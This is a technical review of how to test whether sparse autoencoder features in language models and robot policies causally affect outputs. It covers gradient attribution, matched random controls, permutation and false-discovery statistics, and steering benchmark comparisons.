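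How much the proof matters in practice depends on how many directions the data cover. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the activations in a group varied in at most ten directions, out of hundreds or thousands for each token. In the median case, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside those directions. A much larger and more varied set of prompts could cover the whole space, and the proof would then no longer apply. The proof also allows any smooth output function with moderate growth, while a trained network is one particular function. Activations may therefore still be a decent guide to an intervention's effect in real models, even though the proof shows they can't guarantee a correct prediction, and experiments are needed to find out.

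### Attribution

Anyone who has the model's weights can get the missing information from gradients. The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes as each number in the activation changes. If an intervention turns H into H + Δ(H), its attribution is

E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

where E is the average over prompts. In the two-number example the edit is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0, 1), so the attribution is 0, which is correct.

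Ablating feature j subtracts zⱼdⱼ, its activation times its decoder direction, at each token. If a feature has an activation of 3 on one token and the output rises by 0.1 per unit along its direction, the estimated effect of ablating it there is −0.3. One backward pass gives the gradient at every token of a prompt, so an experimenter can estimate the effect of ablating each of an SAE's thousands of features without running the model again.

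The difference between the probe's prediction and the attribution splits exactly into three terms:

probe prediction − attribution = curvature term + omitted-variable term − covariance term

The curvature term (which Guo and colleagues call the Stein residual) arises because the probe fits one straight line across all prompts, while the model's slope at each prompt may be quite different. The omitted-variable term arises because other parts of the activation rise and fall with the feature in natural text. The probe's slope for the feature includes the effects of those other parts, but the edit leaves them unchanged. The covariance term arises when the size of the edit varies from prompt to prompt along with the model's sensitivity to it. Ablation removes more where the feature is strong, and if the model is also more sensitive there, multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity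 gives the wrong average effect. Steering by a fixed amount has no covariance term.

One small example isolates each term:

| Natural activations | Output F | Edit | Probe prediction | Attribution | Actual average change | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Curvature |
| (X, X) | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | Omitted variable |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ | Covariance |

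The actual change comes from putting the edited values into the formula for F. In the third example, the probe is exactly right, but the attribution is twice the actual change. Attribution is a first-order estimate, so it assumes that the slope at the starting point stays the same throughout the edit. It is accurate for very small edits but can be badly wrong for large ones, including ablations of strong features.

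### The gap in four language models

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one public SAE at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, working out who received an object in a story, and simple arithmetic. The output F was the log-probability of the correct answer. They selected features on 7,063 prompts using FDFI, a statistical method that ranks features by importance while allowing for correlations between them, and measured effects on 1,755 other prompts. The probe was a linear regression that predicted F from the projection of the last token's activation onto the feature's direction.

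For steering by one unit, the median attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model, so where the probe predicted a change of 1, the gradient typically implied a change of 0.03 to 0.05. Random error in the coefficients could make this ratio look small. But in simulations where the probes were right apart from such error, the median ratio was about 7% to 23%, and none of 20,000 simulated medians was as low as the real one. The evidence about individual features is weaker, since the gap was statistically significant for 227 of 756 feature-task combinations.

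Attribution predicted the effects of very small steering steps almost perfectly. It had the right sign in all 380 cases tested, and the median ratio of actual to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001. This mostly confirms that the gradients were correct, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step. The steps changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1% in the median case.

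Ablation is a harder test because the size of the change it makes depends on how active the feature is. Gradients predicted the sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, while probes did so in 17% to 35%.

The probes' rate is well below the 50% expected by chance because each probe read only the last token. If a feature was inactive there, the probe predicted no change, which the scoring counted as wrong. Many of the selected features were active only on earlier tokens. A fairer comparison uses probes that average over all the tokens of the prompt. Their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution for 34% to 54% of features in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, and for about 16% in Llama, though some of these disagreements are probably sampling noise. They also overstated the size of the effect, typically by a factor of 3 to 18. Reading only the last token therefore explains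 much, but not all, of the headline contrast in signs.

Gradients also predicted the sign of an ablation's effect more accurately than its size. Within a task, the correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models.

### Choosing which features to edit

Guo and colleagues illustrate the practical consequence with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first of 39 raised this only to 0.353, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter as large. The gradient closely predicted both results. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability of the right answer by 0.014 and 0.007. The example is weak evidence because they chose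 it after seeing the overall results, using a rule that accepted only tasks where attribution had outperformed FDFI. It was the only case that qualified.

A broader test used 28 combinations of a model and a task. In each, up to ten features were selected by attribution and the same number by each of several other methods, and each set was then ablated on prompts not used for attribution. The attribution sets had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. The advantage over FDFI, which also uses only natural data, was less clear. Attribution did better in 23 of the 28 combinations but worse on average in Gemma 2 2B, and the confidence interval for the overall difference included zero. A good statistical ranking can therefore find features that matter, but it still has to be checked against interventions because it doesn't estimate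 how large the features' effects will be.

Attribution needs the same check when the edit is large. It was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the FDFI-selected features when the steering step equaled the feature's maximum observed activation, and for 65% to 74% when the step was five times that maximum. At the larger step, it was still more accurate than the probe in at least 95% of cases, but it was no longer useful for choosing features. With small steps, attribution identified the feature with the strongest steering response in all 28 combinations. At five times the maximum, it did so in 5, while random choice would average 3.3. Steering experiments often use steps beyond a feature's natural range, as the work on unknown entities did, and the only reliable way to learn the effect of such steps is to run the intervention.

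### Matching directions in a toy model

In a toy model with known concepts, an SAE is commonly said to have recovered a concept if the direction of one of its features has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the concept's direction, ignoring the sign. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether features matched this way have any causal effect on the model. The toy model compressed 32 artificial concepts into eight dimensions and learned to represent 22 of them well. Bal trained one good SAE and one deliberately poor one on the model's activations, found the best-matching feature for each of the 22 concepts, and ablated that feature on inputs where only that concept was present.

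In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) were causally inert. They were never active when their concept was present, so ablating them changed nothing. In the good SAE, 2 of 22 (9%) were inert.

Bal's abstract describes the 77% as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 test, which overstates the result. With the poor SAE's settings, only about 11% of the concepts on average, or two or three of the 22, had a matching feature that passed, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 inert features as having passed. A second run, which controlled the sources of numerical variation, gives a better estimate. In the poor SAE, 18 features passed and 3 of them (17%) were inert. In the good SAE, all 22 passed and 2 were inert.

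Those two failures in the good SAE occurred because the toy model had stored some concepts in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. The SAE learned a single feature for each pair, and because feature activations cannot be negative, that feature was active for one concept and never for the other. The absolute cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the second concept's was still above 0.999.

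Checking when the feature is active would have caught this at once, so the inert features are evidence against matching by direction alone. The steering results bear more directly on whether activity predicts the effect of an intervention. One of these features was never active for the second concept, and ablating it had no effect. But when Bal pushed it in the negative direction, the output for that concept rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average.

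The percentages are weak evidence about language models. The toy model is tiny, its inputs contained one concept at a time during the ablation tests, and the second run used one training seed for each SAE. Language models have no list of true concepts to compare with, so in a similar audit of GPT-2 small, Bal estimated the concept directions from hand-written prompts. Only 7 of 83 concepts matched a feature, even with the threshold for a match lowered to 0.50, and one of the seven matched features was inert.

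### Features that read the input and features that write the output

A feature's position in the model is another reason its activity may not predict its effect. Early layers have to represent what the text contains, and late layers have to determine the next token. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) therefore distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text so far, from output features, which mainly affect what the model writes next.

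They score each feature for both roles. First they multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction most favours. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear in this list. For the output score they steer with the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and see how far the best-placed token in the list rises. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, the output score is the increase in

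(1 − r/|V|) p

Two features of Gemma 2 show the contrast between input and output scores. One, in layer 8, favours forms of the word "primary" and is active on them, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Moderate steering had no clear effect on the sentence "She saw a", and strong steering produced "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The other feature, in layer 22, favours forms of "hair" but has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. A model that predicts the next token has to compute its prediction of "hair" at the token before it, so a feature that promotes "hair" would naturally be active one token early, which would explain the input score of 0.

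Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in roughly the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, and few features scored high on both. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. This may be partly because both scores rely on a short list of tokens to identify a feature, so a feature that represents something more abstract would score low.

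Choosing features by output score improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the steered text, removing the low-scoring features raised the average score for Gemma 2 9B's chat version from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are increases of 1.9 and 1.2 times, smaller than the two- to threefold improvement stated in the abstract. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. The output score itself comes from a small steering experiment, so its success shows that a single small intervention helps predict the results of longer ones, not that anyone can find good steering features from activity alone.

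### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Even if a feature's activations are a poor guide to its effect when steered, SAEs with more readable features might still be better for steering on average. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested this on 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE received an average label score and an average steering score. The steering score combines a judge's ratings of whether the text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, on a scale from 0 to 2.

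The comparison uses Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of SAEs and asks whether the one with the better label score also steers better. Ignoring ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The rank correlation (τ) between an SAE's interpretability and its steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest (τ = 0.54) among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. Among SAEs with 320 or more active features, it was not distinguishable from zero.

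Most features in an SAE steer poorly, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only promising ones. They selected features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its top next token. Selection roughly doubled the steering scores, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, and the relationship with interpretability largely disappeared. τ fell to 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. (A preprint of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* gives −0.07, but for a different quantity, the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's steering.)

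Interpretability could still be relevant to steering despite the drop. The interval is consistent with a weak positive relationship, and the procedure tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best result, which adds noise and tends to pull a correlation towards zero. The study also compares averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a label score predicts which features within an SAE steer best, which is what someone who has already chosen an SAE needs to know. A label score could predict that well even if it is a poor guide to which SAE steers best, or the reverse.

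## Action-relevant: measuring effects against random controls

A claim that a feature is action-relevant needs random controls. Almost any edit to a model's activations changes its output a little, so an effect above zero is weak evidence for the claim.

### Outcome measures

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer, which equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities:

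g = logit(right) − logit(wrong) = ln [p(right) / p(wrong)]

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses it on a standard test for GPT-2, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", not "John".

KL divergence compares the whole distribution before the edit, P, with the distribution after it, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pₜ ln (pₜ / qₜ), summed over all tokens t

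Task accuracy is the share of prompts the model answers correctly. The measures can disagree, as in an invented example with a three-token vocabulary where "France" is the right answer.

| | France | Italy | the | Logit difference, France − Italy | KL from unedited | Top token is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0 | Yes |
| Edit A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 | Yes |
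| Edit B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.33 | No |

Accuracy misses edit A, and the logit difference misses edit B. KL divergence detects both, but it doesn't show whether the answer got better or worse. It also can't be negative, so even harmless disturbances produce a positive average.

The choice of measure can change a conclusion. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a simplified network scored 0.67 for matching the original when the score measured only whether both gave the same answer, and 0.58 when it used a capped KL divergence. The confidence intervals for the two scores did not overlap, although they did under milder interventions. An experimenter should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results.

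Longer generated text requires other measures, such as a judge's ratings or the share of texts that contain some phrase, and robots require measures of movement and task success. Automatic checks on text can miss serious damage. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered a small Qwen model, and the usual checks for loops and very short outputs flagged none of 96 texts. Only 12 of those texts had a normally varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

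### What each control rules out

| Control | What the experimenter does | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Null edit | Runs the whole procedure but leaves every feature at its own value | The effect comes from losing the SAE error term, from a bug or from random sampling of text |
| Random features, matched in frequency and activation | Ablates other features that are active about as often and as strongly | Removing any equally active feature would do as much |
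| Random directions, matched in size | Steers equally far along random directions | Any push of this size would do as much |
| Shuffled assignments | Reassigns texts to groups at random and repeats the search for features | The best of thousands of features would look this good by chance |

If a null edit that keeps the error term has any effect, there is a bug. If the model samples text randomly, the difference between null runs with different evaluation seeds gives the noise level.

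Matching random control features to the tested feature's activation is important for ablation because ablating a more active feature makes a larger edit. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, so ablating an unmatched random feature usually does nothing, and almost any active feature would have a larger effect.

Random directions are often a weaker control than matched features. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction that later layers use, while an SAE learns its directions from the model's activations. Having a larger effect than random directions therefore shows that a feature's direction matters, but not that the feature differs from the SAE's other features. Steering with random directions still does harm, and at the size Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used, it cut vocabulary variety to 0.65 of its unsteered level.

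When an experimenter steers with several features at once, the random control has to be as long as the sum of the steering vectors. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used three unit-length directions with pairwise cosines of −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110. Their sum has length √(3 + 2(−0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)), or 1.91, so steering by 500 along each direction moves the activation by about 955. They compared this with a random step of length 1,000.

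They also used shuffling to check their search for features that are more active in answers to introspective questions than in recipes and practical instructions. In each of 200 shuffles, they randomly reassigned the texts between the two groups and recorded the largest difference in average activation across all 32,000 features. No shuffle matched the real difference (p < 0.005). This control tests the association they used to find the features, but not the effects of steering them.

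### The permutation p-value

Suppose an experimenter ablates a feature, repeats the ablation with K matched controls, and finds that b of the controls have an effect at least as large. Then

p = (1 + b) / (1 + K)

The added 1s count the feature itself. If the feature were no different from its K controls, each of the K + 1 effects would have probability 1/(K + 1) of being the largest. With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one control has an effect at least as large as the feature's, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

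K is the number of controls, not prompts. Running 20 controls on a million prompts measures each control's effect very precisely, but p still can't fall below 0.048.

### Testing many features

A researcher who tests 1,000 features at the 5% level should expect about 50 false positives even if none of the features does anything special. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the features it accepts. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

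p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m

and accepts the k features with the smallest p-values. With m = 1,000 and α = 0.05, a feature that passes alone needs a p-value of at most 0.00005. Since the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), this takes at least 19,999 controls.

The requirement is looser when many features pass together. With 999 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which equals 20 × 0.00005, so the procedure accepts the features that beat every control if there are at least 20 of them. With 20 controls, at least 953 features would have to beat every control.

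Giving each of 1,000 features its own 19,999 controls would take nearly 20 million control ablations. Features with similar frequency and activation can share a pool of controls, but their p-values then depend on one another, and the procedure's guarantee holds only for p-values that are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. Shortlisting 20 features by attribution and testing only those takes less computation. A single feature then needs a p-value of 0.0025, which requires 399 controls.

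The shortlist and the final test should use different prompts. If 1,000 features have no effect and each is measured with random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the largest measured effect will be about 3.2 on average, but the same feature will average zero on new prompts. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by selecting features on one set of prompts and measuring their effects on another. If the experimenter picks the steering strength that works best, that choice should also use different prompts from the final test.

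### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate without large numbers of controls. The method gives each feature a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but no information about the outcome beyond what the real features already carry. A classifier then receives both. If βⱼ is its weight on feature j and β̃ⱼ its weight on the knockoff, the score is

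Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

A feature with no real association is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with scores below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have scores above t. The method uses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the target false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia 70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. At q = 0.1 it selected 129 features, so at most 11 had equally strong negative scores (12/129 = 0.093).

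A feature that fails the test may still be associated with the outcome, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious doesn't follow. The guarantee is also approximate, because the knockoffs assume a bell-shaped distribution while SAE activations are mostly zero. The test measures association with the sentiment of the text, not with the model's action. A knockoff exists only in the table of activations, so it can't be ablated in the model. The method can therefore only supply a shortlist for intervention tests.

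### Checking results as they come in

Interventions take a lot of compute, so researchers often check early results and stop once they seem clear. This invalidates an ordinary p-value. Testing at the 5% level at each of ten equally spaced checks raises the chance of a false positive to about 19%.

A test built from e-values avoids the problem. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. We can reject the null at level α when the e-value reaches 1/α. The product of independent e-values is also an e-value, so the test can accumulate evidence one prompt at a time.

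For example, an experimenter could ablate the target feature and a freshly drawn matched control on each new prompt, counting a win when ablating the target does more damage. The experimenter keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 1.5 after a win and by 0.5 otherwise. If the chance of a win is at most half on each prompt, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The experimenter can stop once the score reaches 20, for example after eight straight wins (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6) or after eleven wins and two losses. This result would show only that the feature has a larger effect than a typical control, not that it has a larger effect than nearly all controls.

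Asiaee tested a more refined version on a GPT-2 circuit of 13 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The betting method needed 102 samples to establish that restoring these heads' normal values on corrupted prompts recovers at least 90% of the logit difference on average. An older method, which also stays valid when results are checked repeatedly but does not use the scores' low variance, needed 1,875. The betting method would also work for SAE features, since it needs only a score with fixed limits.

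A researcher who tests many features this way still has to correct for the number tested. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) recommends e-values for combining dependent results, which is relevant to SAEs because their features are often active together.

### Ablating features shared across prompts

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* applies matched feature controls to three SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. The tasks were copying sequences, completing made-up rules, translating words, and Word Content. In Word Content, the prompt assigns an answer, such as "find", to a set of trigger words, such as "produce" and "smell". The model has to give that answer when the triggers reappear among distractors.

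For each SAE and task, the researchers selected the features that were active at the final token on at least 90% of correctly answered examples and were consistently active there across different prompts. They ablated the whole set at that token, keeping the SAE's error term. They then ablated 20 control sets of the same size in the same way, matched on how often and how strongly their features were active. Accuracy without ablation is 100% because the test used only examples that the model got right.

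| SAE design and task | Features ablated | Accuracy after targeted ablation | Accuracy after control ablations (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, Word Content | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6 ± 4.0% |
| Matryoshka, rule completion | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1 ± 4.6% |
| TopK, rule completion | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7 ± 1.8% |
| ReLU, copying | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3 ± 0.4% |

Targeted ablation did more damage than the average control in all 12 combinations of SAE and task. Comparing it only with the unedited model would have been uninformative, because that test gives p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰ in every combination. This includes ReLU copying, where ablating the targeted features lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points more than the controls did.

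The study also gives a p-value for the controls, but it tests whether random ablations lower accuracy at all, not the gap between targeted and control ablation. For TopK Word Content, a t-test on the 20 control runs gives p = 4.7 × 10⁻⁷, which matches t = (100 − 93.6)/(4.0/√20), or about 7.2.

The permutation p-value for this case is 1/21, or 0.048. Every control must have done less damage than the targeted set, because twenty numbers with a mean of 93.6 and a standard deviation of 4.0 cannot include one as low as 18.4. The gap of 75 points, almost 19 standard deviations, is much stronger evidence than the p-value alone. But 20 controls leave little margin for testing all 12 combinations. The published averages show that the targeted set must have done more damage than every control in 11 of them. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% would find all 12 effects significant if the same was true in the twelfth,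 and none if it was not.

The ablations removed whole sets, so they don't show that each feature in a set is action-relevant.

### One feature, many directions of effect

The same study asks whether removing a feature changes the output in the same way each time. The researchers ablated each feature separately on up to 64 prompts where it was active and recorded the change in every token's logit. If vᵢ is the direction of the change on prompt i, scaled to length one, the consistency over n prompts is the average cosine between pairs:

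C = Σ ⟨vᵢ, vₖ⟩ / [n(n − 1)], summed over all i ≠ k

A value near 1 means the feature always pushes the logits in the same direction. Only 3 of the 239 features selected for the four tasks had one consistent direction. The effects of 74 were diffuse, and 159 fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested for. Among features that carry the country of a city and had enough data, 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 had a consistent direction in the three SAEs. Between 14% and 36% of these country features had effects largely confined to a few directions.

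A feature that helps with copying has to promote "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another, so its effect on a given token can change direction between prompts even if its role stays the same. Averaging can then hide the effect. If an ablation raises a token's logit by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average change is zero. Measuring accuracy, or the logit of each prompt's correct answer, is safer. The figures come from one layer of one model, so other layers may behave differently.

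### Steering three features at once

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared the effects of steering Qwen3 1.7B with single features, a joint set of features and random directions. The three features had labels concerning philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. Steering all three by −500 left the outline of a recipe intact but filled it with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+". The researchers counted texts with such placeholders on six prompts, three of which were practical tasks.

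| Condition, with edits of similar size | Texts with placeholders | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three features together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.8–18.7% |
| Philosophy feature alone | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 0.2–6.0% |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 0.1–0.5% |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 | 0–1.1% |

The other sets of three are the best control. Their features were also active on practical texts, and they matched the original set in the length of their sum. Suppressing them produced no placeholders, so suppressing three active features isn't enough by itself to explain the effect. But between 8% and 54% of their outputs failed the basic checks for loops and length, compared with 4% for the original set. The original set stands out for the kind of damage it does, not the amount, and the placeholder count specifically measures the code-like fillers that suppressing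 this set produces.

The interval for random directions is calculated as if the 2,400 texts were independent, but they come from 50 directions with 48 texts each. Because only six texts cont2ain placeholders, at most one direction can have had a rate as high as 9.7%. The permutation p-value is therefore 1/51 or 2/51, about 0.02 or 0.04, which is reasonable evidence of a difference from random directions. The comparison with the five other sets is more relevant, but five controls allow a p-value no lower than 1/6, which is too high for significance.

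A similar comparison on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B showed a much larger gap. Joint steering produced broken text on 58% of practical prompts, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same size.

### Single-word features across three SAE families

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to one word and its close variants. They ablated each feature on 4,096 passages of web text and measured the change in its word's logit wherever the feature was active. Each feature's control was a random feature from the same SAE with an average activation within a factor of two of its own.

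For each layer, a Mann–Whitney test compared the two groups by rank to test whether the single-word features tended to lower the logit more than the controls did. After one Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all 208 layer tests, 178 were significant.

| Model | SAE family | Significant layers | Features whose word recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
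| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

A significant layer doesn't mean that every feature in it matters, and many of the effects are small. Ablating a feature for an ordinary noun lowered the noun's logit by 0.063 on average, which reduces the word's odds by about 6% if the other logits stay the same. Only 13% of these features changed the logit by more than 0.1. Number features were stronger, with an average drop of 0.52, or about 41% of the odds. (If all logits fall together, the probabilities don't change, so the logit difference would have been a safer measure.)

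Activation strength doesn't explain the effect. Even among the least active quarter of features, the single-word feature did more damage than a control with similar activation in roughly 64% to 72% of pairs. Cho and colleagues had selected features whose directions resembled the vector for a word, and they worried that this might explain the effect. They added controls with a similar resemblance, and the effect remained significant in eight of the nine layers tested.

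The last column of the table measures redundancy. After an ablation, Cho and colleagues converted the activations at the same layer directly into token scores and checked whether the word's rank stayed within twice its value before the ablation. It nearly always did with LlamaScope, which suggests that other features at that layer also represented the word.

Cho and colleagues attribute this contrast mainly to how each SAE family was trained, and in their abstract they describe it as a contrast on the same base model. But the main results include LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so differences between the models could also explain the contrast. GemmaScope and BatchTopK can be compared properly, on 627 matched words in the same two Gemma models. BatchTopK features had a larger effect on the word's final rank, but the difference was small (a rank correlation of 0.12). A cautious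 researcher would still repeat the ablations after switching SAEs or retraining one from a new seed.

### Comparison with a difference-in-means direction

Beating random controls makes a feature action-relevant, but it doesn't show that the SAE was needed to find a good direction. A stronger comparison is the difference in means, which takes texts with and without a concept and subtracts their average activations:

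w = mean of h with the concept − mean of h without it

An experimenter can steer along w exactly as along a feature's direction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (January 2025) compared the two in *AXBENCH*, using 500 concepts, 144 labelled texts per concept, and two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For every concept, they chose the steering strength on five instructions and scored the result on five others. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, so a zero on any rating makes the score zero.

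| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detecting the concept (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The difference in means beat the labelled SAE feature at both detection and steering, although for steering it won on only 59% of concepts. The concepts came from automatic labels of the SAE features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' weakness. Using the labelled texts to choose features closed most of the gap in detection but did not improve steering.

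Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to the tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. After removing features with a low output score, they kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned each feature's steering strength by cross-validation. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, and far above AxBench's scores for SAEs and the difference in means. They still scored below prompting. Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so most of the gain came from better matching of features to labels.

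This is good evidence that AxBench understated what well-chosen SAE features can do. The title's claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" is less secure, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the difference-in-means score from AxBench, which used other concepts and layers, instead of running the method on their own tags. Their concepts may also be easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. They say AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept, so individual tuning is unlikely to explain the improvement.

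Lamsiyah and colleagues ask that claims about control be tested against baselines with matched supervision and selection. Here, that baseline would be a difference in means computed from the same tagged posts at the same layers, with its strength tuned in the same way. The SAE pipeline used thousands of human tags to choose its features, and the same tags could just as easily be used to compute a difference in means.

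## Action effects in robot policies

A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", into motor commands. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, outputs each command as seven numbers, each with 256 possible values. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a vision-language backbone that processes the images and the instruction, and an action expert that turns the result into a chunk of 50 continuous commands. Researchers mostly test these models in simulators such as LIBERO, which has four suites of ten tasks. A rollout is one full attempt at a task, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task.

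Showing that a feature is action-relevant is harder in a robot policy than in a language model. Motor commands have no vocabulary, so nobody can label a feature by listing the tokens it promotes, and almost any edit changes a continuous command a little. Each command also changes what the camera sees next, so one edit affects every later input. Each test takes a full rollout, which often yields only a success or a failure. With 50 rollouts per feature (five on each of ten tasks) and a true success rate of 68%, the standard error is 6.6 percentage points. A permutation test needs at least 19 matched controls to reach p = 0.05, so at 50 rollouts each, testing one feature would take 1,000 rollouts.

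### One action and a whole rollout

Suppose the policy π receives the observation oₜ and the instruction g at step t, and an edit turns it into π′. The single-action effect compares the two on the same observation:

π′(oₜ, g) − π(oₜ, g)

The closed-loop effect is the difference between whole rollouts with and without the edit, for example in success rate. After the first step, the robot running the edited policy is in a slightly different position, so the two policies no longer receive the same observations.

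The two effects can differ greatly. Suppose an edit pushes the arm δ = 1 mm sideways at every step, and the policy corrects a share k of the existing offset e each time:

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)eₜ + δ

The edit adds the same offset, δ = 1 mm, per step in both cases. With k = 0, the arm is 10 cm off after 100 steps, so the robot will probably miss the object. With k = 0.2, the offset settles at δ/k, or 5 mm, and the robot may still grasp it.

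Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, replaced OpenVLA's activations with an SAE's reconstruction. In an extreme case, at layer 16, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. Small errors change which of the 256 possible values the model picks for each action dimension, and the robot typically ends up barely moving. The camera image then stops changing, so the policy gets no new visual input that could start it moving again. π0.5 kept a success rate above 95% when its activations were replaced in the same way. Jin and colleagues keep the SAE error term in their ablations so that they don't mistake damage from reconstruction error for the effect of a feature.

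How long an edit lasts also matters. Jin and colleagues ablated one selected feature per task in π0.5's action expert for different parts of the rollout, on 12 tasks with 15 starting states each. The unedited policy had succeeded from all of these states.

| Feature and period of ablation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Selected feature, last 10 steps | 83.9% |
| Selected feature, last 30 steps | 71.1% |
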